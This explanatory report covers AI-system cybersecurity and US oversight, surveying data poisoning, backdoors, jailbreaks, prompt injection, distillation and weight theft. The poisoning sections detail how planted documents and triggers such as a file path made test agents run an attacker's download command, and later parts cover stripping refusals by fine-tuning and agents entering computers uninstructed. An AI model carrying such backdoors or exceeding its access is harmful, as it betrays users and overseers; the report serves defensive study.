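# Cybersecurity of AI systems and the role of congressional oversight

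## What there is to protect in an AI system, and who is responsible

Cybersecurity of AI systems means protecting AI models, and the data, software and computers around them, from theft, tampering and disruption. Much of it is ordinary computer security, because models run on ordinary computers, but it also includes defending against attacks that work only on systems that learn from data. In the United States, private companies own most of the leading models. Congress monitors their security through oversight, its review of how federal agencies and the companies it may regulate behave.

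A model is a large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The most capable general models are called frontier models, and laws often define them by the amount of computation used to train them.

### From raw data to a working agent

Developers of a large language model begin by collecting text, most of it from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of its computing budget. No staff could read that much, so a developer never knows everything the collection contains. An attacker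 who can put text on pages that the developer will copy can try data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data to make the trained model misbehave. One possible aim is to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present.

Training then runs in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good answers before applying reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of answers human raters preferred. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from these later stages, so someone who wants a model without refusals will aim at them. Instead of the training data, an attacker can also target the outside software libraries developers rely on, or the finished models from other companies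 that many build on. Tampering with either can put a backdoor into a product without a break-in at the firm that sells it.

Training an AI model produces a set of files containing the model's weights. A thief who copies these files obtains the result of all the money spent on data and computation. Security engineers call copying data out of a protected system without permission exfiltration. A company can close an abusive customer's account, but it cannot recover a copied file, and the new holder can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Some developers publish their weights, so they no longer need to keep them secret, but users still need to know that the copy they downloaded is genuine.

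Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send queries over the internet, so an attacker at this stage needs only an account. The attacker may try to extract private training data, read the developer's standing instructions to the model, or get a forbidden answer, which is called a jailbreak. A rival may collect answers in bulk to train its own model. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, a common and often legitimate technique that becomes an attack when someone does it at scale against the owner's terms.

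The last stage is use. Software companies connect models to search engines, mailboxes and company databases, and they build agents, which are AI models that act through tools, for example by browsing, running code or sending messages. At this stage, an attacker may be after the user's documents and passwords, which the agent can reach, rather than the model itself. The typical attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

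### Three aims, and NIST's catalogue of attacks

Security engineers judge computer systems by three properties, all of which apply to AI. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read what the system holds. A chatbot breaches it by revealing a patient's record from its training data. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system or diverted it from its purpose. Vassilev and colleagues mention doctored stop signs that a vision model mistook for speed limit signs. Availability means that users can get the service when they need it. An attacker can reduce it by sending queries designed to use as much computation as possible, which slows the service for everyone else.

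The National Security Agency (NSA) runs US electronic intelligence and protects military and intelligence networks. The page of its *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the task as keeping AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

NIST's taxonomy, whose current edition dates from March 2025, is more detailed. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The main classes are these:

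| Attack class | What the attacker must control | Stage | What the attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Training | A degraded model, wrong answers on chosen subjects, or a backdoor |
| Model poisoning | The weights of a model that others will build on | Training | A backdoor that later users inherit |
| Evasion (predictive AI) | The input that the model has to classify | Deployment | A wrong classification |
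| Privacy attacks, including model extraction | Queries | Deployment | Facts about the training data or the model itself |
| Direct prompting, including jailbreaks | Queries | Deployment | Forbidden answers, hidden instructions, training data |
| Indirect prompt injection | Documents or web pages the model will read | Deployment | Leaked user data, or an agent that works for the attacker |

For generative systems, NIST's taxonomy adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the model will produce. A jailbroken model may leak nothing and work perfectly for everyone else. NIST still counts this as a security failure, though that is partly a matter of definition.

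A white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the system, including its weights, can mount stronger attacks than a black-box attacker, who can only send queries and look at the answers. Theft of weights therefore does a second kind of damage, because the thief can study the stolen copy at leisure and look for inputs that will also defeat the original.

The NIST catalogue covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves conventional intrusions to other taxonomies. It therefore does not include the use of a stolen password to copy a frontier model's weights. Anyone who used it as a complete checklist for AI security would miss what may be the most expensive loss a developer can suffer.

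### Who attacks

Criminals mostly go after the software around the model. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), prepared for a House hearing on 4 June 2026, describes a criminal group known as TeamPCP that claimed responsibility for tampering with several popular code repositories. The targets included a widely used package, and the attackers likely stole secret keys that programs use to log in to AI services. Joyce, a vice president at Google's threat intelligence group, also said that frontier models remain highly resilient to direct compromise. Google sells such models, so that claim deserves some caution. The repository attacks are easier to believe, since criminals have attacked other software in similar ways for years.

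Competitors want an AI system's capabilities without paying to develop them, and distillation gives them many of those capabilities without a break-in. States may want the same thing, or a way into an opponent's military systems. The NSA says adversaries are already using and testing tools against AI systems, though its public page gives no examples. Commercial and state motives overlap. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, warned at the same hearing that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI, which state-linked hackers could then use against the United States.

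Insiders are a different problem because they already have the access that other attackers are trying to gain. An engineer with legitimate access to the weights doesn't need to get past the outer defences and already knows how the system works. That engineer may be aggrieved, bribed or under pressure from a foreign government.

### Why ordinary security is necessary and not enough

Most of the measures that protect a model are familiar. Meserole argued that frontier AI does not require new security practices, and pointed to access controls, continuous monitoring, layers of defence and penetration testing, in which friendly specialists try to break in. The argument is persuasive for weights on a server, because they are files and the industry knows a good deal about protecting files.

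That argument is less persuasive for the model's behaviour, and Meserole's own testimony put the boundary in about the right place. The computer an agent runs on and the tools it may call can be put under fixed rules that allow or block an action. The model and the software wrapped directly around it fail in probabilistic, hard-to-predict ways that traditional security was not designed to handle.

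A flaw in an AI model is harder to fix than a flaw in ordinary software. When someone reports a flaw in a web browser, an engineer finds the faulty lines, rewrites them, tests the result and sends it to every user. A model's behaviour comes from its training data and is spread across billions of weights that nobody can read like code, so an engineer who finds a model responding to a hidden trigger, or backdoor, has no line to delete. More training may help, but the backdoor may remain. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted after later users fine-tuned the model, and other work in which they persisted through additional safety training.

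Language models also receive instructions and data together, as one stream of text. Databases once had a similar weakness, which let attackers type commands into a form that expected a name. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no such separation, so whether a model treats a sentence as an instruction or as text to summarise depends on its training.

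Developers also cannot prove that their defences work. Designers of cryptography can often prove a method secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on some common defences. Developers adopt a defence because it seems to work in practice, and a new attack can defeat it. A company can therefore show legislators test results, but it cannot guarantee that its model is secure.

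### Three problems that hearings often mix

The June 2026 hearing had "The AI Security Landscape" in its title. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, members and witnesses discussed hackers who use AI to find software flaws, insecure code from AI coding tools, Chinese models with public weights, distillation, and government surveillance. Only some of these topics concern the security of AI systems, so it helps to distinguish three things.

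Attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning data, stealing weights and hijacking agents, harm the developer or its users. The obvious remedy is better security at the companies that build and run the systems.

People can use an AI system to attack others without breaching the system's own security. Joyce described a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyse exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). Stronger protection of the model's weights does nothing against an attacker with a working account. Limiting access and fixing everyone else's software faster help more.

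Some AI agents also enter computers that no one told them to enter. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described growing public anxiety over reports of out-of-control agents. In these cases the developer's system is the intruder, and the remedies are containment and testing before release.

The three problems overlap. A thief who takes a model can use it to attack third parties, and Meserole pointed out that distillation passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards. An agent that follows planted instructions can look, from the outside, exactly like one that misbehaved on its own. Investigators would have to find the planted text to tell which problem they had.

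### Who is responsible

No single federal agency is responsible for the security of AI systems. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The names of two bodies below now include the new term, but documents from before that date use the old names.

- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water.
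- NIST, in the Commerce Department, writes standards and guidance, including the taxonomy above, which companies are free to ignore.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and security weaknesses; its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.
- The NSA's AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, works on the security of AI in national security systems and among military suppliers.
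- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose security practices are unfair to consumers or fall short of what they promised.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress.

CAISI works most directly with frontier models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main government contact for testing and lists searching for backdoors in adversaries' models among its tasks. Its access depends on voluntary agreements. In a bulletin, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow for evaluating models before their release.

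CAISI is small for such a job. ABC News put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent director and no longer published its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. Two former officials said anonymously that the centre's connection to the White House was also changing, and that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office there. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying an account from the news site The Information, gave the number of officials as three, all senior. Critics fear that politics could influence the centre's findings, while others expect that closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention. Congress will find it harder to judge the centre's work while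 the reports stay unpublished.

The Associated Press story makes a useful comparison with car safety. Federal researchers crash-test cars themselves, publish the results and set national standards. With AI, the government tests what companies agree to show it, and in September 2026 Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing". Congress does not run the servers that store the model weights and has no engineers inside the companies, so its influence on their security is mostly indirect. It can fund and direct the agencies, pass laws that impose duties on developers, and use hearings and letters to make public what companies would rather keep private.

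## Attacks on training data and on the software models are built from

AI developers take text, datasets, software packages and finished models from strangers, and an attacker can tamper with any of these materials. Most of the evidence on poisoned training data comes from experiments on fairly small models, but malicious packages and model files are already in circulation.

### How poisoned text gets into a model

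An attacker first has to put text where a developer will collect it. Many public datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content. In one method, known as split-view poisoning, an attacker buys the domain of a listed site after its registration lapses and replaces the content. According to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000. For COYO-700M, a collection of images and captions, it can cost as little as $60.

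Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, and developers download them. An attacker who adds false text to pages shortly before a snapshot can get it included before volunteers remove it. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Attackers can plant text in training data by posting comments on web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such comments would reach a training set. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming live sites, they swapped poisoned comments into stored copies of the pages and ran these through developers' data-processing tools. The poisoned comment survived conversion to plain text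 in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for length, language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that a page picked at random would carry a planted comment into a training set.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final collection has to try roughly 190,000 pages. Only about 6,500 of those would have a comment section, a modest number for automated commenting software. Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements, which failed because their text never appeared in the extracted page.

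Once the poisoned text is in the collection, ordinary next-token training is enough to create the backdoor. If a rare phrase occurs only in the poisoned documents, and the same kind of text always follows it, the model learns to produce that text after the phrase. Clean documents don't weaken this association because none of them contains the phrase. The backdoor stays inactive until the finished model reads the trigger phrase, for example in a prompt that the attacker types or a web page that an agent opens.

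TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who poison training data to make the models useless rather than to plant a backdoor.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieved documents

Anyone who can post on the web can try to poison pre-training data, but the planted behaviour has to survive all the training that follows. A poisoned example has more influence in the much smaller fine-tuning set, but that set is harder to reach because developers usually assemble it privately. An attacker might infiltrate or bribe the outside contractors who supply some of this data, though there is much less research on how practical that would be.

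An attacker can also poison documents that a model looks up after training, such as a company's files or the notes an agent keeps from earlier sessions. A false document can change the model's answers without changing its weights. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported on research by the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page became a stored "fact" that an agent trusted in unrelated tasks weeks later. The victim can delete such an entry after finding it, but removing something from the weights may require retraining the model. When the planted text contains instructions instead of false facts, the attack is a form of prompt injection.

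### Does a bigger model need more poison?

Earlier experiments on pre-training assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so under that assumption an attacker would need to control a larger amount of data to attack them, and the largest models look fairly safe.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. For each size they used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned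 documents at random positions in the training data and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was intended to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

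The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 13-billion-weight model had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest one, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The table compares that figure with the whole training set and with the number of documents an attacker would need if success depended on the percentage of data poisoned.

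| Weights | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed at a fixed 0.1% | Documents needed to keep the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 | about 5,400 |

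For the largest model, the old 0.1% assumption overstated the attacker's work by a factor of about 600. For the 11-trillion-token collection mentioned earlier, 0.1% would be 6.5 million such documents. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale, but there was no sign in the experiments of the number rising.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in further tests. They trained a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. When they varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, success still depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it through the company's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the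 dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In a formula fitted to these results, the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases as the dataset grows. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well.

Souly and colleagues tested only gibberish and a change of language, which are about the simplest behaviours an attacker could plant, and they did not show that their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. When they ran a small imitation of that training, using examples of German questions answered in English, the attack's success rate fell to almost zero on the public model and below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those examples targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against.

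### What later experiments found

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps by seeking a backdoor that would make an agent do something harmful and would survive a realistic training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands into a computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time and so use the same backdoor for any later purpose.

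Two design choices made the attack stronger. Earlier poisoning attacks used imitation conversations in which the assistant obeys the trigger. Hu and colleagues instead wrote ordinary-looking technical documents, such as change logs and forum answers, that state the rule as a fact. They also tried using any file path containing the word "anthropic" as the trigger. An attacker would not need to plant this trigger, because an agent working on Anthropic's machines would constantly encounter such paths.

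With the file-path trigger and the plain documents, the finished agent with 4 billion weights issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts. With the imitation conversations, it did so on 3.2%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols hidden in material attached to an unrelated task, the rate was 10.5%. In all these tests, the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a single malicious command as success, which favors the attacker. That measure is reasonable for an agent that thousands of people use every day, but less so for a single session. On a standard set of clean prompts, the agents never issued the command, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on ability tests.

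The results look worse than those of Souly and colleagues, but the 92.7% rate required about half a million poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents and used the rare-symbol trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 short documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 long ones that reliably produced gibberish. The 250-document threshold therefore doesn't apply to every behaviour, and behaviours useful to an attacker seem to need far more poison than crude ones. By Graf and colleagues' estimate, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get half a million documents into the training data through comments alone.

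It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate of the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite with a different kind of poison. They planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and a model with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. The two results may be compatible, because fine-tuning on general conversation could plausibly remove a mild preference between two companies but would rarely teach a model anything about a particular file path. Neither team tested a model close to frontier size.

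The percentage of training data that is poisoned matters when an attacker only wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared poisoned and clean models on clean text and found that the relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows Δ ≈ C·p^a, where p is the share of poisoned tokens and C and a are constants fitted to the data. If the training objective changed smoothly with p, theory would require a to be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Activists who want to ruin chatbots this way would need to poison a noticeable share of the whole web.

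### Getting the training data back out

Attackers can also use a finished model to learn about its training data. Models memorise some of their training text word for word, especially text that appeared many times. An attacker can sometimes extract this text by supplying the start of a passage and letting the model continue. A related attack, membership inference, tests whether a specific record was in the training data. The attacker compares how well the model predicts that record with how well it predicts similar records it has not seen. An unusually good prediction suggests that the model was trained on the record. This attack recovers no new text, but membership alone can expose private information. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on records of patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

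Differential privacy limits this kind of leak with a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds random noise during training, so that including or omitting any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε, called the privacy budget, is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 and an attacker learns almost nothing about any one person. When ε is 5, the factor is about 148 and the guarantee means little. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate, so developers have a reason to choose a larger one. The guarantee covers single records, so it is much weaker for a secret that appears in hundreds of documents.

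Removing names and other identifying details from training data is a cheaper safeguard. Agencies from eight countries recommend it in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance on AI supply chains that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners published in March 2026. They acknowledge that it reduces the harm from extraction but does not prevent it. It also does not help when thieves take the stored data directly. The guidance mentions several prominent leaks in 2025 that began with the compromise of an outside service provider. A company that sends its records to a vendor for storage or labelling depends on that vendor's security as well as its own.

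### Tampered model files and malicious packages

A company that builds on somebody else's published model downloads it as a file. Some common file formats can hold program code as well as weights, and the code runs as soon as a user loads the file. An attacker can take a popular model, add a few lines of code and upload the result under a plausible name. The NCSC-NZ guidance cites research from 2025 in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms without setting off the security checks. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, which antivirus software seldom scans.

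A file with no malicious code in it can still contain a backdoored model. An attacker can make one cheaply by fine-tuning a public model on poisoned examples, then publish the altered weights. In a test reported by the Taiwanese technology site TechNews (*AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026), Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run malicious code.

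The best-documented crimes involve ordinary software packages. An AI product may use hundreds of them. Volunteers maintain many of these packages, which is one reason members of Congress have proposed funding open-source security. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish an altered version of a package. Every developer who installs the update runs the attacker's code with the developer's own permissions, and the code can search the machine for passwords and keys. The TeamPCP attacks on code repositories, mentioned earlier, were of this general kind.

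Coding agents increase the risk because they can install packages without a person checking the name. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (October 2026), Mario Vuksan argued that nearly all of the year's AI agent incidents came through the software supply chain. Vuksan co-founded a company that sells supply-chain security, and "nearly all" depends on what counts as an incident. His basic point is still sound, because a developer who spends months checking training data can be compromised by one bad software update.

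There is much less public evidence of poisoned training data. The NCSC-NZ guidance states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it names no victim or attacker. Such attacks may be rare, or they may go unnoticed, since a well-made backdoor doesn't change the model's ordinary behaviour.

### The defences and their gaps

The 2025 NSA guidance lists ten practices for protecting data, including encryption, access controls and secure deletion. The guidance is advisory, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that military suppliers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review it. The 2026 guidance is based on a text that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the previous October, and it adds more on model files and software.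 Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined this time, and the NSA is the only American agency listed as a partner.

Both documents emphasize knowing where data comes from. A provenance record shows the origin of each item and every later change. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, and a digital signature also shows who vouched for it. Hashes work well against split-view poisoning because, if the dataset's publisher lists a hash for each item, the downloader can discard anything that has changed. But hashes cannot reveal poison that was already there when the publisher computed them. Text crawled from the open web usually has no trusted original to compare it with.

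The NSA and its partners suggest trusting material crawled from the web only if it appears on many different sites. This stops an attacker who owns a single domain but does little against one who uses automated comments to put the same claim on thousands of unrelated sites.

Filtering means removing suspicious text before training, and the NSA guidance calls it "a best-effort endeavor". A filter has to be extremely good to help against a small backdoor. If it catches 99% of the poison, the attacker can get 250 documents through by planting 25,000. Filters also look for odd text, but the documents Hu and colleagues wrote read like normal technical prose. Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the strange strings used in gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived.

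The agencies also recommend adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poison. This makes sense for general damage to quality, since Halder and colleagues found that the damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. It looks like poor advice for backdoors. Souly and colleagues increased the amount of clean data mixed in with the poison a hundredfold during fine-tuning, and it made almost no difference. Training on clean data after the poison did weaken the backdoor, though slowly in some of their tests.

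Backdoor detection comes after training. Souly and colleagues describe several approaches:

- Scanning inputs for strange strings raises many false alarms, because real data is full of strange strings, and it misses a trigger as ordinary as a file path.
- Rewording inputs before the model reads them can break a trigger that depends on exact words, but a trigger that depends on meaning may survive.
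- Searching the model for its trigger is hard when the defender knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.
- Retraining on harmless examples can fail on large models.
- Classifiers that compare suspect models with clean ones need examples of backdoored models to learn from, and a new kind of backdoor may not resemble them.

Defences for model files and packages are more mature. Formats that store only weights prevent a file from running code when someone loads it, but they don't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves. According to the NCSC-NZ guidance, these formats rarely have serious drawbacks. The guidance also recommends that organisations keep an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and software in a product. Once a bad package is reported, a company with such a list can find out in minutes whether it is affected, but the list gives no warning before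 then.

Customers can also ask a supplier to certify that its model contains no "known compromised data", as the NSA and its partners advise. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a developer who has failed to detect poisoned data can still sign it in good faith.

Since no one can guarantee that training data is clean, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, their backdoored agent has to issue a command, and software outside the model can block that command or ask a person to approve it. This should work well against a command that downloads and runs an unknown script. It would help much less against a coding agent that writes a subtle flaw into a program, because that would look like normal work. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pre-training data can cause such behaviour.

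## Theft of model weights and copying through the public interface

Attackers who want a model's abilities can steal its weights, which gives them an exact copy but requires a break-in or an insider's help. They can also distill the model through its public interface, which requires only an account but produces a rougher imitation. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

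### What a thief gains

Most of the cost of a frontier model comes before anyone uses it, in research, data and months of computing. Running the finished model is much cheaper. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, takes up a terabyte. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of these chips, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars, can hold the whole model. A state hacking unit running a stolen model would need far less hardware than a company serving millions of customers.

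The thief can also remove the safeguards. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics chip and less than $200 to fine-tune the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, until it refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two tests. Anyone holding the weights of a closed model could try the same thing. Filters that screen questions and answers usually run as separate software on the developer's servers, so the thief doesn't have to remove them.

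A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, and the file doesn't teach the thief how to build the next one.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A connection that carries one gigabit per second can move a terabyte in about 2.2 hours, so an intruder who got in at night could finish before the staff came to work. At one megabyte per second, the same copy takes 11.6 days.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
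|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years |

If engineers limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, an intruder who has beaten every other control still needs days or weeks to copy them out, which gives the security team time to notice. Such a limit is practical because the text a service sends is much smaller than the weights. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes, so a service that sends a million such answers an hour needs only about 1.1 megabytes per second. A thief who hid the weights in that traffic, and kept to 1% of it to avoid attention, would need almost three years.

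Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early versions of these limits. It expected them to become tight enough that an intruder would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's network.

There are ways around a network limit. A thief can first halve the size of the file by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight, with only some loss of quality. Services that produce images or video need faster connections, which make a theft easier to hide. Developers also have to move weights themselves, for example to a cloud company's data centre, and an administrator who can lift the limit for those transfers can also lift it to steal the weights. A network limit also does not stop someone from copying the file onto a drive and walking out with it, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

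### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight security usually rely on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes the method in a summary of the same title. The team identified 38 ways to obtain weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each. It then set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the most capable attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

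| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
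| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as keeping few copies of the weights and giving few people access to them. Developers have not always followed even these practices. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common.

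SL5 requires things that companies can't simply buy. Nevo and colleagues suggested networks cut off from the outside for training and research, physical limits on bandwidth, and special hardware that would let people use a model without exposing its weights. They expected this to take years and to need help from the government's security agencies. Nevo later called for a national effort, and wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that weaker attackers will also become more dangerous as AI models help them. If that is right, an attacker with a $1 million budget may soon be able to do what once took $10 million, and a system built to SL3 would offer less protection even if nobody changed it.

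Later work has made the scale more precise without replacing it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top level into a first set of requirements for data centres. Its stated aim is a standard that suits AI development and leaves researchers as productive as possible. That is sensible, because staff tend to find a way round rules that stop them doing their work.

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the approach to what it calls algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make models better. Engineers can lock a file of weights in a few places, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of them away. The report lists 44 attack methods and defines five more levels for describing protection, matched to the same five kinds of attacker. It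 doesn't tell companies which level to choose.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed their technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI had kept its weights secure, but a competitor might have found the discussions more useful than an ageing model.

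### What developers claim and what outsiders can check

Anthropic made one of the more specific public claims about protecting model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3" standard. The company described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. The standard covered theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not by sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. On RAND's scale, this looks like SL3 without the protection against skilled insiders, and it is well short of SL5.

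The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale. It recommended protection of about SL2 for models with several kinds of dangerous ability, and about SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These were targets for future models, so they don't show what level Google had reached.

Outsiders have little information about how well companies protect their model weights. *Security* gives only its speaker's personal estimate of current security, because nobody states it publicly. Many technology companies hold general security certificates, for which an auditor checks that the company follows its own procedures. These audits don't test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a particular file. Some state laws now require large developers to publish their security practices, but the developers write these accounts themselves. Companies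 also have a good reason to say little, since a detailed description of their defences would help an attacker. A confidential inspection by a government body could avoid that problem if the inspectors were competent and the company let them in.

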